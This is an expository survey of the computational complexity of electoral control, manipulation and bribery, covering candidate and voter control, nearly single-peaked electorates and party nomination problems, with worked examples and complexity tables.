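Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced constructive control in 1992, and Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe added destructive control in 2007. Yang counts eleven standard types of each, seven of which concern the candidates. The chair can add a limited or unlimited number of candidates from a pool of unregistered ones, whom the voters have also ranked, or delete a limited number. The chair can also split the candidates into two groups for a preliminary round. This has four versions, depending on whether one or both groups hold a preliminary election, and on whether candidates who tie there all advance or all drop out. In the other four types, the chair adds some voters, deletes some, or splits them into two groups that each send winners to a final, with the same two ways of treating ties.

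*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) connects these types of control with familiar tactics. Getting supporters to the polls adds voters, while holding the election on an inconvenient date or in a hard-to-reach place deletes some. Gerrymandering splits the voters into groups, and encouraging a spoiler to run adds a candidate.

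If only a Condorcet winner can be elected, adding candidates cannot help the chair's preferred candidate p, because p must still beat all the original candidates. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) notes that this rule is immune to constructive control by adding candidates but easy to control by deleting them. The chair deletes every candidate p does not beat.

Under most rules, at least some types of control are possible but NP-hard to plan. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this holds for every standard type of constructive control under Copeland's rule when a draw is worth half a point. Copeland's rule was the first natural rule with easily computed winners shown to have this property, after a 15-year search. If a draw is instead worth nothing or a full point, adding an unlimited number of candidates becomes easy to plan.

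### Deleting voters under d-approval

Under d-approval, deciding whether the chair can make a candidate p win by deleting at most k voters is NP-hard for every fixed d ≥ 3. Bredereck and colleagues explain in their 2014 list of challenges why the version in which p must win outright is nevertheless fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k.

1. The chair never needs to delete a voter who approves p, since this costs p a point and no rival loses more than one. So p's score is fixed.
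2. Rivals with fewer points than p are harmless. Every other rival must lose at least one point. Deleting k voters takes points from at most d·k rivals, so if more than d·k rivals are level with p or ahead, the answer is no.
3. The only voters worth deleting approve at least one of these dangerous rivals and not p. The algorithm puts voters who approve the same dangerous rivals into one class. A voter approves at most d of them, so the number of classes is at most about (d·k)^d.
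4. Voters in the same class are interchangeable. The algorithm tries every way of dividing up to k deletions among the classes and checks whether p wins.

With d = 2, the same thirteen voters give candidate a 7 points, b 11 and c 8. The chair wants a to win. The four b > c > a voters and the two c > b > a voters belong to the same class, because all six approve b and c. Deleting any five of them leaves b with 6 points and c with 3, so a wins with 7.

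For d = 3 and k = 2, there are at most 6 dangerous rivals, 41 classes and 903 ways to choose the deletions, even with millions of voters. For k = 5, there are up to 575 classes and about 5 × 10^11 ways, so the method is practical only for very small k.

This argument does not give a kernel of polynomial size. The number of classes is bounded, but a class can contain any number of voters, and so can the group that approves p. An algorithm cannot shrink these groups separately, because that would change the rivals' leads over p. Wang and colleagues, whose method Bredereck and colleagues describe, therefore rebuild the election. They keep only certain voters who approve dangerous rivals but not p, then add new voters and harmless candidates to restore each dangerous rival's lead over p.

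The new election can be small because only the rivals' leads over p matter, as with the gaps in Borda manipulation. Scores of 400,002 for a rival and 400,000 for p might become 7 and 5, which preserves the lead of 2. Each deletion reduces a lead by at most one, so the chair can succeed only if every lead is at most k − 1. For every fixed d, the size of the new election is polynomial in k.

If d is not fixed, the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by k. A voter may then approve any number of dangerous rivals, so d·k no longer bounds their number. If all these rivals are level with p, the chair needs k voters who do not approve p and who together approve every dangerous rival. This is Set Cover, with the rivals as elements and the voters as sets.

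### Prices, weights and divided electorates

Some voters may be more expensive to delete than others. Bredereck and colleagues studied this case under approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. In their 2017 paper on integer programs with convex costs, they proved that adding or deleting voters with individual prices is in FPT for the number of candidates, m.

Suppose p has 10 approvals, b has 12 and c has 11, and p needs only a tie. The chair must then delete at least two voters who approve b but not p, and at least one who approves c but not p. A voter who approves both b and c counts towards both requirements. Voters who approve the same set of candidates differ only in price, so the chair starts with the cheapest. The integer program needs one whole-number variable for each set of rivals, or 16 variables for five candidates. The technique used for bribery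 with flat fees also handles the rising prices here.

The same approach works if voters have different weights but equal prices, in which case the chair starts with the heaviest voters. Researchers previously knew only that this problem was in XP. If both prices and weights vary, the covering problem behind the program is NP-hard even with only one element. This is the case where a chair faces a single rival and must choose the cheapest set of voters with a large enough total weight, which is the knapsack problem.

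Splitting the voters into two groups is harder to express as an integer program, because the result depends on two preliminary elections and a final. For Copeland's rule, Faliszewski and colleagues try every possible combination of head-to-head results in the two groups. With four candidates, there are six contests with three possible results each, so there are 729 patterns per group and 531,441 pairs of patterns. For each pair that would let p win the final, an integer program checks whether some split of the voters produces it. The program has one variable for each kind of vote, the number of such voters in the first group.

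When there are few voters, all these problems are easy for the same reason lobbying is. There are only 2^n ways to delete voters or split them into two groups, so the chair can try them all.

### Candidate control with few voters

With few candidates, candidate control is easy to solve by brute force. If there are ten, a chair who wants p to win has only 2^9 = 512 ways to delete rivals. But many elections have few voters and a long list of candidates. Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, give the example of a hiring committee with a handful of members and hundreds of applications. Somebody has to shorten the list before the vote, and could influence the result by doing so. The members of a small committee may also know one another well enough to predict the votes.

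The results for the parameter n depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Adding candidates so that p wins | Deleting candidates so that p wins | Adding or deleting candidates so that somebody loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| plurality | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT | FPT |
| veto | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT |
| d-approval, fixed d ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP | FPT |
| maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | polynomial | polynomial |
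| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters | polynomial |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters | polynomial |

The algorithm for deleting candidates under plurality is short. Take a committee of five, in which b has three first places and a and p have one each:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | p > a > b > c > d |
| 2 | a > p > b > c > d |
| 3 | b > c > d > a > p |
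| 4 | b > c > a > d > p |
| 5 | b > d > a > c > p |

The algorithm guesses which voters will have p in first place after the deletions. If it guesses voters 1 and 2, it must delete a, whom voter 2 prefers to p. Now p has two first places and b still has three. Further deletions can't lower b's number, so the algorithm must delete b too. Voters 3 and 4 then have c in first place and voter 5 has d, so p ties with c for the most first places. In general, the algorithm keeps deleting candidates who have too many first places until none are left, then checks whether it has deleted at most k candidates. It does this for each of the 2^n possible guesses.

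A committee of 12 with 300 applicants requires about 15 million steps (2^12 · 12 · 300). Adding candidates is much harder. The XP algorithm tries all 300^12, or about 5 × 10^29, combinations of first choices.

Chen and colleagues found it surprising that deletion is harder under veto, since the two rules are so similar. It seems to be harder because deletions are no longer forced. Under veto, a rival with too few last places threatens p. The chair can either delete that rival or delete the candidates below the rival in some votes, so that the rival becomes last there. Choosing between these options for many rivals at once is much harder.

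### Why adding candidates is hard under plurality

When the chair adds candidates under plurality, the new candidates must take enough first places from the leader, but none of them may end up with more first places than p. Chen and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness by a reduction from a variant of the colour problem in the previous section. In this variant, one point of each of h colours must be chosen so that every two chosen points are linked. The reduction turns each point into an unregistered candidate and each link into two such candidates, one for each direction.

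The registered candidates are p and the leader q. Each has h loyal supporters, and another h³ voters prefer some of the point and link candidates to q, and q to p. Since p has only h votes, q must lose all h³ of the other votes, and each added candidate can take at most h of them. The chair can add only h² candidates, so each must take exactly h.

The rankings make this possible only if the newcomers are one point of each colour and the links between them. For each ordered pair of colours, two voters list the points of the first colour together with their links to the second. One voter puts each point just before its links, and the other puts it just after. If the chosen link ends at the chosen point, each gets one vote. Otherwise, whichever comes earlier in the list gets both votes, and some newcomer ends up with more than h votes. For h = 3, the election has 33 voters, however large the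 network is.

### Ten voters under Borda

Under Borda, not even an XP algorithm exists unless P = NP. The proof for deleting candidates uses graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard even for these graphs, but their edges can always be divided into four groups so that no two edges in the same group share an endpoint. The proof therefore needs only a small number of voters.

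The points and links become candidates again, along with p and one other candidate. Each group of links gets two voters with opposite rankings, except that both rank each link in the group above its two ends. Two more voters adjust the scores so that every link candidate scores one more than p and every other candidate scores less than p.

A candidate's Borda score is the number of times, over all votes, that the candidate is ranked above another candidate. When the chair deletes a point candidate, each remaining candidate loses one point for every voter who ranked them above the deleted one. With ten voters, almost every candidate, including p, loses five points, but the three links that end at the deleted point each lose six, which removes their lead over p. To make p win, the chair has to delete at least one end of every link, so the deleted points form a vertex cover.

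### Copeland's rule

Nadja Betzler and Johannes Uhlmann studied candidate control under Copeland's rule in 2009. They represented the head-to-head contests as a network with an arrow from each winner to the loser, as in the hardness proofs for Kemeny's rule. If a draw is worth nothing, for example, the chair has to delete candidates until no one has more outgoing arrows than the chair's preferred candidate, p. Betzler and Uhlmann showed that control by adding or deleting candidates is NP-hard for a constant number of voters if a draw is worth nothing or a full point. Chen and colleagues extended this result to all values in between.

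The numbers of voters in the table above are not the smallest for every version. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* lists NP-completeness with six voters for deleting candidates and eight for adding them if a draw is worth nothing, and with ten for deleting and eight for adding if a draw is worth a full point. If voters may have cyclic preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, each voter's preferences are themselves a network of arrows. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that two voters are then enough for NP-hardness in every type of candidate control that is NP-hard in general.

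### Preventing a victory

Destructive control is easier under all these rules because the chair needs only one candidate to do better than the unwanted one, q, even if a third candidate wins. The algorithm for d-approval guesses which candidate will overtake q, and then only the scores of these two matter.

When candidates can be added, each voter can rank a newcomer above both of the two candidates, between them or below both, so five voters give 3^5 = 243 possible patterns. Newcomers with the same pattern affect the contest in the same way, and adding more than d of them has no more effect than adding d. The algorithm can therefore keep at most d candidates with each pattern, however large the pool is. Under plurality, a more direct method takes about 2^n · m · n steps.

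Under maximin, the chair never has to add more than two candidates to keep a candidate q from winning. One ends up with a higher score than q, and the other does well enough against q head-to-head to bring q's score below the first one's.

### Candidates who come in groups

If a hiring committee rejects an applicant for having too few publications, it should also reject everybody with fewer. Chen and colleagues model this by giving each candidate a bundle of others who must be added or deleted along with them. The chair pays only for the candidate whose bundle it is, so k limits the number of bundles. In this combinatorial variant, far fewer cases are tractable:

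| Rule | Adding, p wins | Deleting, p wins | Adding, q loses | Deleting, q loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plurality | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-hard, 1 voter | FPT | NP-hard, 3 voters |
| veto | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-hard, 1 voter | FPT | NP-hard, 1 voter |
| d-approval, fixed d ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-hard, 1 voter | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-hard, 2 voters |
| maximin | NP-hard, 6 voters | NP-hard, 1 voter | polynomial | NP-hard, 5 voters |
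| Borda | NP-hard, 2 voters | NP-hard, 1 voter | NP-hard, 2 voters | NP-hard, 2 voters |
| Copeland | NP-hard, 3 voters | NP-hard, 1 voter | NP-hard, 3 voters | NP-hard, 3 voters |

The proof for a single voter reduces from Set Cover. Each element and each set becomes a candidate, and the voter ranks all the elements first, then p, then all the sets. The bundle of a set contains its elements. To get p to the top, the chair must delete every element, and the way to do this by choosing the fewest candidates is to choose sets that together cover all the elements. The argument works for every rule that elects a candidate whom all voters rank first.

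The bundles in this proof encode the whole Set Cover instance, so the votes play almost no part and the hardness depends on bundles that overlap in complicated ways. In the committee's case, with publications as the only criterion, each bundle contains the next smaller one, so the chair can remove any number of applicants from the bottom of the list with a single deletion. The problem becomes hard when different candidates have bundles for unrelated reasons.

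### Parliaments and agendas

*Coalition Tactics* (2026) extends control to parliamentary elections, where parties are added or deleted to help a coalition. With the number of added or deleted parties as the parameter, every case is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard except two in which control can never help. These are adding opposition parties and deleting the coalition's own parties, when parties need no minimum share of the vote to enter parliament and only the coalition's joint result matters. With a minimum share, deleting a coalition party can help, presumably because a small party's supporters may switch to a partner that does get in.

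*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) examines two procedures in which voters consider the candidates in a fixed order, as parliaments often do with competing proposals. Control by adding or deleting voters is in FPT when parameterized by the number of candidates m. The paper also gives hardness results for adding voters or candidates that hold even when the parameter combines the number of additions with the number of registered voters or candidates. Some of these problems stay hard with only one or two registered candidates. The problem can therefore be hard even with a short official ballot if the pool of possible additions is large. The paper also uses the number of candidates or voters remaining after deletion as a parameter, which is the natural choice when a chair draws up a short list from a long one.

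An approximate solution might be enough for a chair who can make a few more changes than the minimum. In 2014, Bredereck and colleagues suspected that control would be harder to approximate than bribery, even in FPT time, because many hardness proofs for control reduce from problems that are hard to approximate. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) studies the optimization versions of adding and deleting candidates or voters, including in elections with weighted votes.

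## Electorates that are nearly single-peaked

Some hard election problems become easy, even with many candidates and voters, when all voters judge the candidates along one common line, such as from left to right. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea of such electorates, called single-peaked, in 1948. Real electorates rarely fit the pattern exactly, so researchers use an electorate's distance from it as a parameter.

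### Candidates on a line

An electorate is single-peaked if one can place the candidates on a line so that each voter's liking falls away on both sides of a favourite. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, give an example with five candidates, which could be tax rates of 10 to 50 percent:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 > 20 > 30 > 40 > 50 |
| 2 | 30 > 40 > 20 > 10 > 50 |
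| 3 | 40 > 30 > 20 > 10 > 50 |

Each voter's top two rates are next to each other on the line, and the top three and top four also form unbroken stretches. A voter who likes 10 percent best and 50 percent second would break this pattern. A voter's last choice is always at one end of the line, so at most two different candidates can come last across all the votes. The thirteen-voter election of the first section is not single-peaked, because a, b and c each come last in at least one vote.

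Majorities in a single-peaked electorate never form a cycle. Take three candidates x, y and z, with y in the middle, so that nobody ranks y last among the three. If a majority prefers x to y, those voters all rank z below y, so a majority also prefers x to z. This rules out a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and the same argument with x and z exchanged rules out the reverse cycle. Longer cycles are impossible too, so a Kemeny ranking orders each pair of candidates as the majority does.

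When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, and if the rule elects that candidate, no voter gains by lying. But Faliszewski and colleagues point out that people use plurality or approval voting even when one issue dominates, and that median voting does not protect against control.

### Using the line to choose voters

Suppose the chair of an approval election may add up to k voters from a pool and wants candidate p to at least tie for first place. This problem is NP-hard in general, but Faliszewski and colleagues solve it in polynomial time if each voter approves consecutive candidates on the line. For example, let the candidates be a, b, p, c and d, in that order, with 6, 3, 4, 5 and 2 approvals. The pool has four voters, who approve {b, p}, {a, b, p}, {p, c} and {p, c, d}.

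1. The chair adds only voters who approve p. No rival can then gain on p, so those who are not already ahead are harmless. Only a and c matter here.
2. The algorithm starts with the nearest rival to the right who is ahead, which is c. To catch up with c, p needs voters whose stretch stops before c. It does not matter exactly where it stops, because the candidates between p and c are harmless.
3. Among these voters, the algorithm prefers those whose stretch reaches least far to the left, since they help the fewest rivals on that side. It therefore adds the {b, p} voter, not the {a, b, p} voter, and p and c both have 5 approvals.
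4. The algorithm continues with any rivals further to the right who are still ahead, then treats the left side in the same way. To catch up with a, it adds the {p, c} voter, and a, p and c tie on 6.

Starting with the {a, b, p} voter would have raised a's score to 7, and the chair would have had to add three voters instead of two. The algorithm only has to sort the pool instead of trying every group of k voters.

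Toby Walsh began this line of research in 2007 by showing that manipulating STV with weighted votes is NP-hard even with a single-peaked electorate and three candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues then found polynomial-time algorithms for many manipulation and control problems, and Felix Brandt, Markus Brill, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra did the same for bribery. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys these results, including that swap and shift bribery take polynomial time in single-peaked electorates under several rules, such as Borda.

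There are also exceptions, such as control by deleting voters under Borda, which Yongjie Yang showed remains NP-hard. For Borda manipulation when all votes have equal weight, Yang and Jiong Guo gave polynomial algorithms for one and two manipulators, although the problem with two is NP-complete in general. Elkind and colleagues list the case of three or more manipulators as open. Having more candidates can even make manipulation easier. If each voter gives one point to every candidate except three, weighted manipulation is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more.

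### Measuring the distance from a line

Many network problems that are easy on trees remain tractable when the treewidth is small, and Bredereck and colleagues proposed looking for similar measures for elections. The main ones are easy to compare on the thirteen-voter election, with the candidates on the line a, b, c:

| Measure | What it counts | Thirteen-voter election |
|---|---|---|
| mavericks | voters to delete so that the others fit the line | 2 |
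| deleted candidates | candidates to delete so that all voters fit | 1 |
| swaps per voter | the most swaps of neighbours that any voter needs to fit | 1 |
| single-peaked width | size of the largest group, after merging candidates whom every voter ranks consecutively | 3 |
| peaks | the most peaks in any voter's ranking along the line | 2 |

The two c > a > b voters are the mavericks. They prefer both ends of the line to the middle, so their preferences have two peaks. Swapping a and b in their ranking gives c > b > a, which is single-peaked.

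The measures lead to different results. Here, voter control means adding or deleting voters, and candidate control means adding or deleting candidates:

| Measure | Stays tractable | Becomes NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| mavericks | voter control under approval voting (FPT); candidate control under plurality (XP); weighted veto manipulation with up to m − 3 mavericks | weighted Borda manipulation with three candidates (1 maverick); weighted veto manipulation (m − 2); Kemeny rankings (2) |
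| deleted candidates | weighted veto manipulation with up to m − 3 deletions | weighted veto manipulation (m − 2 deletions) |
| swaps per voter | candidate control under plurality (XP) | candidate control under plurality (m − 2 swaps); weighted Borda and veto manipulation with three candidates (1 swap) |
| single-peaked width | Kemeny rankings (FPT) | weighted Borda and veto manipulation with three candidates (width 3) |

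### Trying every choice for the mavericks

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, use the term mavericks for voters who do not follow the common line, for example because they judge candidates by religion. Their algorithm for adding voters under approval voting handles q mavericks in the pool as follows:

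1. It tries every possible set of at most k mavericks to add, and discards the others from the pool.
2. It replaces every maverick who is now in the electorate with several voters who approve one candidate each. This leaves all approval totals unchanged, and a voter who approves only one candidate always fits the line.
3. It lowers k by the number of mavericks added and runs the algorithm for single-peaked electorates.

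The algorithm tries at most 2^q sets, or 1,024 for q = 10, so the problem is in FPT for q. Only mavericks in the pool count towards q. The electorate may already contain any number of them, because the algorithm uses only their total approvals. When the problem is to delete voters, the algorithm tries every set of mavericks to delete and marks the remaining mavericks as undeletable.

The approach also works when only a Condorcet winner can be elected. If a non-maverick's favourite is to the left of p, the candidates that voter prefers to p form an unbroken stretch next to p. These voters differ only in the length of that stretch, so it is always best to delete those with the longest. The same is true on the right, so after choosing which mavericks to delete, the algorithm only has to decide how many other voters to delete on each side. Several forms of bribery under approval voting can still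 be solved in polynomial time if the number of mavericks is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input size.

Candidate control under plurality is harder to extend. In a single-peaked electorate, the number of first places a candidate receives depends only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side, so an algorithm can work along the line. But a maverick's first choice can depend on any candidate, so Faliszewski and colleagues guess the final first choice of every maverick. With 100 candidates, there are up to a million guesses for three mavericks and 10^20 for ten. The exponent grows with the number of mavericks, so the algorithm is only XP. An FPT algorithm for adding candidates is unlikely, because the problem is W[1]-hard for the number of voters n, as described in the previous section, and an electorate cannot have more mavericks than voters.

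### When one maverick is enough

Weighted manipulation is much more sensitive to mavericks. Suppose three candidates are on the line in the order a, p, b, and a coalition wants p to win under Borda. Without mavericks, nobody ranks p last, so p gets at least one of the three points in each vote. At most one rival can then be ahead of p, and the manipulators can all rank p first and that rival last.

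A single maverick can put both of p's rivals ahead of p. Suppose a maverick of weight 6 ranks a > b > p, and a voter of weight 3 ranks b > p > a. Then a and b have 12 points each, and p has 3. If manipulators with a total weight of 6 all rank p first, p ends with 15 points, so each rival can gain at most 3. The manipulators must therefore split into two groups of equal weight, which is the NP-complete problem Partition again.

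Under veto, where a candidate loses a point for each last place, Faliszewski and colleagues found that the number of mavericks an election can have before the problem stops being easy depends on the number of candidates, m. Voters who fit the line can rank only its two end candidates last. Each maverick can rank at most one of the other m − 2 candidates last, so with at most m − 3 mavericks, at least one of these candidates gets no last places from voters outside the manipulating group. If the manipulators don't rank that candidate last either, only a candidate with no last places can win. The manipulators could instead rank that candidate last, but Faliszewski and colleagues prove that they can still make p win exactly if no other voter ranks p last.

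 The reason is that the limit on mavericks includes the manipulators, so even with their votes some candidate has no last places at all.

With m − 2 mavericks, every candidate between the two ends can get last-place votes, and the problem is NP-complete. With two mavericks, it is therefore NP-complete for four candidates but easy for five.

### Elections that are always close to a line

Every election with three candidates is close to single-peaked by most of these measures. Deleting one candidate makes it single-peaked, and so does at most one swap per voter. No ranking has more than two peaks, and no group of candidates can have more than three members. Any problem that is NP-hard with three candidates is therefore para-NP-hard for all four of these parameters. This includes weighted manipulation under Borda, veto, Bucklin and STV. The number of mavericks can be large even with three candidates,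 so hardness results for that parameter need separate proofs.

Swaps are more useful for candidate control under plurality. If each voter is at most t swaps away from fitting the line, whether a voter ranks a candidate first depends only on the t + 1 nearest remaining candidates on each side. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to solve the problem in polynomial time for every fixed t. But the problem is NP-complete if each voter may have one favourite who doesn't fit the line, perhaps because of a shared religion. Moving that favourite back into place can take many swaps.

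Elkind and colleagues report that finding a winning committee under the Chamberlin–Courant rule is in FPT when parameterized by the number of deleted candidates and in XP when parameterized by the number of mavericks, but is NP-hard if voters may have up to three peaks.

### Ballots that list only favourites

Menon and Larson (2015) showed in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* that manipulation can become hard again, even without mavericks, when ballots are incomplete, meaning that voters may rank only their top candidates and leave the others tied at the bottom.

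Suppose a ballot listing only one of three candidates gives that candidate one Borda point and the others none. On the line a, p, b, two voters of weight 33 each list only one candidate, the first a and the second b. Both ballots fit the line, but p gets none of the points a middle candidate would get from complete ballots. Four manipulators with weights 3, 5, 6 and 8 can raise p to 44 points, so a and b can each gain at most 11 without overtaking p. The manipulators must again split their weights equally between a and b, as in the earlier example of weighted Borda manipulation.

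The result depends on how officials count short ballots. The problem is also NP-complete if unlisted candidates share the remaining points equally. But if a candidate listed alone gets the full two points and the others get none, the manipulators can simply list p alone.

Menon and Larson also found a rule that is harder to manipulate when the electorate is single-peaked. The rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. With short ballots and three candidates, weighted manipulation is easy in general but NP-complete in single-peaked electorates, because the restriction rules out votes that would give the manipulators a simple strategy. In 2009, Faliszewski and colleagues conjectured that single-peakedness never makes manipulation harder under a natural voting rule, though they considered only complete ballots.

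### Kemeny rankings near a line

Single-peaked width works well for Kemeny's rule. Elkind and colleagues illustrate the concept with a city that wants to build a library on its main street and has several possible sites, with several designs for each. If voters care most about the location, they rank all designs for each site consecutively. Their preferences over sites are then single-peaked, but their preferences over designs can be arbitrary.

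In such an election, the majority between two sites is the same whichever of their designs are compared. These majorities form no cycle, so a Kemeny ranking can order the sites by majority and order the designs for each site separately. With six sites and four designs each, the subset algorithm for Kemeny rankings considers 6 × 2^4 = 96 subsets instead of 2^24, or about 17 million. In general, the exponential factor is 2^w for width w. Denis Cornaz, Lucie Galand and Olivier Spanjaard proved in 2013 that finding a Kemeny ranking is in FPT for this parameter.

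Bounding the number of mavericks does not make Kemeny's rule tractable. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three voters, and deleting any two of them leaves a single-peaked electorate, because the candidates can be placed on the line in the remaining voter's order. The problem is therefore NP-hard with only two mavericks.

Adding a second dimension can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose voters and candidates are points in a plane, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. Peters cites a 2022 proof by Bruno Escoffier and colleagues that computing Kemeny rankings is NP-hard for such electorates. If all the points are on a line, the electorate is single-peaked and the problem is easy.

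### Finding the line

Most papers on attacks follow Walsh in assuming that everybody knows the line, as voters often do with political parties. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, show that an algorithm can then compute the distance in polynomial time for all the measures they study. Without a known line, it is still easy to test whether an electorate is exactly single-peaked, but some of the distances are hard to compute:

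| Measure | Complexity if the line is unknown |
|---|---|
| mavericks | NP-complete |
| deleted candidates | polynomial, about m³ · n steps |
| swaps per voter | NP-complete |
| single-peaked width | polynomial, about m³ · n steps |

Elkind and colleagues sketch a hardness proof for mavericks that starts from Vertex Cover. Each vertex of the graph becomes a voter, and each edge becomes three candidates. The voters for the edge's two ends each rank a different one of these three last among the three, and all other voters rank the remaining one last. In a single-peaked electorate, at most two of any three candidates can be ranked last among the three. Making the electorate single-peaked therefore requires deleting a voter at one end of every edge, or else deleting all voters except the two for some edge.

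The search is still feasible when the number of mavericks, q, is small. Every electorate that is not single-peaked contains one of a few forbidden patterns, each involving at most three voters. An algorithm can find such a pattern, try deleting each of its voters in turn, and repeat. This takes at most 3^q branches, or 59,049 for q = 10.

### How close real ballots are

*Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) reports that real elections are almost never single-peaked. According to Elkind and colleagues, PrefLib contains no single-peaked election with complete, strict rankings. A perfect fit is unlikely when voters rank many candidates, because few of the possible rankings fit a given line. Each ranking that fits can be built from last place upward by repeatedly taking a candidate from either end of the remaining line, so only 2^(m−1) rankings of m candidates fit.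 For ten candidates, that is 512 of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

The evidence on near fits is more mixed. Faliszewski and colleagues refer to studies of American elections with few candidates in which most voters fit a left–right line. But even a small share of mavericks can be too many for the algorithms. With 1,000 voters, the number of sets to try rises from about a million when 2% are mavericks to about 10^30 when 10% are.

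Elkind and colleagues' survey describes a 2013 study in which two sets of Irish election data came close to being two-dimensional single-peaked when a few candidates were ignored in each vote. Two-dimensional single-peakedness is a much weaker property than the one-dimensional version, since it allows majority preferences to form cycles. Under one definition in the survey, every election with at most four candidates has this property.

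## Parties choosing their nominees

In candidate control, one chair decides who stands, but in most political elections the parties decide, and they may replace a nominee who is polling badly. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) gives two recent examples. In 2020 Poland's Civic Platform replaced the winner of its primary, Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska, with Rafał Trzaskowski, who lost, and in 2024 the US Democrats replaced Joe Biden with Kamala Harris, who also lost.

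In *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?* (2016), Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues turned this choice into two computational problems. Every candidate belongs to one party, and each party nominates exactly one of its members. The election then uses only the voters' rankings of the nominees. As in most of the models so far, everyone knows how all voters rank all potential nominees.

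- Possible President asks whether a given party can nominate somebody who wins for at least one choice of nominees by the other parties.
- Necessary President asks whether the party has a candidate who wins whatever the other parties choose.

The definitions vary slightly. The 2016 paper and the two 2026 papers below count a tie for first place as a win, while *Hardness of candidate nomination* (Cechlárová, Lesca and colleagues, 2023) and *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* require an outright win. Cechlárová and Schlotter ask the second question about a given candidate p instead of a party, but a party can check its members one by one.

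In the first question, the other parties act as if they were helping the party, and in the second, as if they had united against it, so neither question predicts what they will do. A "no" to the first question is especially informative, because it means that the party cannot win at all. Predicting the nominations is a problem in game theory. For elections that only a Condorcet winner can win, Grzegorz Lisowski showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether the parties have a stable set of nominations, in which no party would gain by switching its nominee.

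### An example with three parties

Suppose party A can nominate a₁ or a₂, party B can nominate b₁ or b₂, and the third party has only p. Fourteen voters rank the five potential nominees:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | p > a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > b₂ |
| 3 | a₁ > a₂ > p > b₁ > b₂ |
| 3 | b₁ > b₂ > p > a₁ > a₂ |
| 3 | a₁ > b₁ > p > a₂ > b₂ |

There are four possible elections, with these scores for A's nominee, B's nominee and p:

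| Nominees of A and B | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | 6, 3, 5 | 17, 9, 16 |
| a₁ and b₂ | 6, 3, 5 | 17, 6, 19 |
| a₂ and b₁ | 3, 6, 5 | 6, 17, 19 |
| a₂ and b₂ | 3, 3, 8 | 14, 6, 22 |

Under plurality, a₁ is a necessary president, because A wins with a₁ whichever candidate B nominates. b₁ and p are only possible presidents. b₁ wins if A nominates a₂, and p wins if both A and B nominate their second candidate. Under Borda, p wins three of the four elections and B cannot win any. p beats all four others head to head, by 8 to 6 or by 11 to 3. Removing candidates does not change these contests, so p is a necessary president under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, such as Copeland, maximin and Schulze.

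### Plurality

The last three voters in the example vote for p only if neither a₁ nor b₁ stands. Either party can take these votes from p, and if one does, it no longer matters to p whether the other does too. This kind of interaction makes the problem hard under plurality.

Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, under plurality, Possible President is NP-complete and Necessary President is coNP-complete, even if no party has more than two members. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but its "no" answers are the ones that are easy to check. Here, a list of nominees against whom p loses shows that p is not a necessary president.

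*Parameterized Complexity of Party Nominations*, by Misra, uses the number of parties, t, as the parameter. If the largest party has s members, there are at most s^t possible elections, and an algorithm can check each of them. This puts both questions in XP for t. Five parties of four candidates each give 1,024 elections, so the method is good enough for a typical presidential race, but 20 parties of five candidates each give about 10^14 elections. Misra proved that Possible President is W[2]-hard for t.

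Cechlárová and Schlotter later proved the same for Necessary President. Their reduction starts from Hitting Set, the W[2]-hard problem of choosing k elements that include at least one from each of several given sets. One instance has the elements 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and k = 2.

1. There are k parties whose members are copies of all the elements, so each of these parties chooses one element by nominating its copy. Two further parties have one member each, p and a rival w.
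2. If there are M sets, 2M + 1 voters rank p first and 2M + 2 rank w first. In the example, p starts with 7 votes and w with 8.
3. Each set has two voters, who rank all copies of its elements first and p next. They vote for p only if no party has nominated an element of their set.
4. If the parties nominate 2 and 3, every set contains a nominated element. So p gets no further votes and loses by 7 to 8. If they nominate 1 and 4, the voters for {2, 3} vote for p, who wins by 9 to 8.

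The other nominees cannot win, since they share at most 2M votes. So p is a necessary president exactly if no k elements hit every set. There are only k + 2 parties, so the problem is W[2]-hard for t. Misra's proof for Possible President uses nearly the reverse construction, in which the nominees block votes that would otherwise go to the rival, and p wins exactly if they block all of them.

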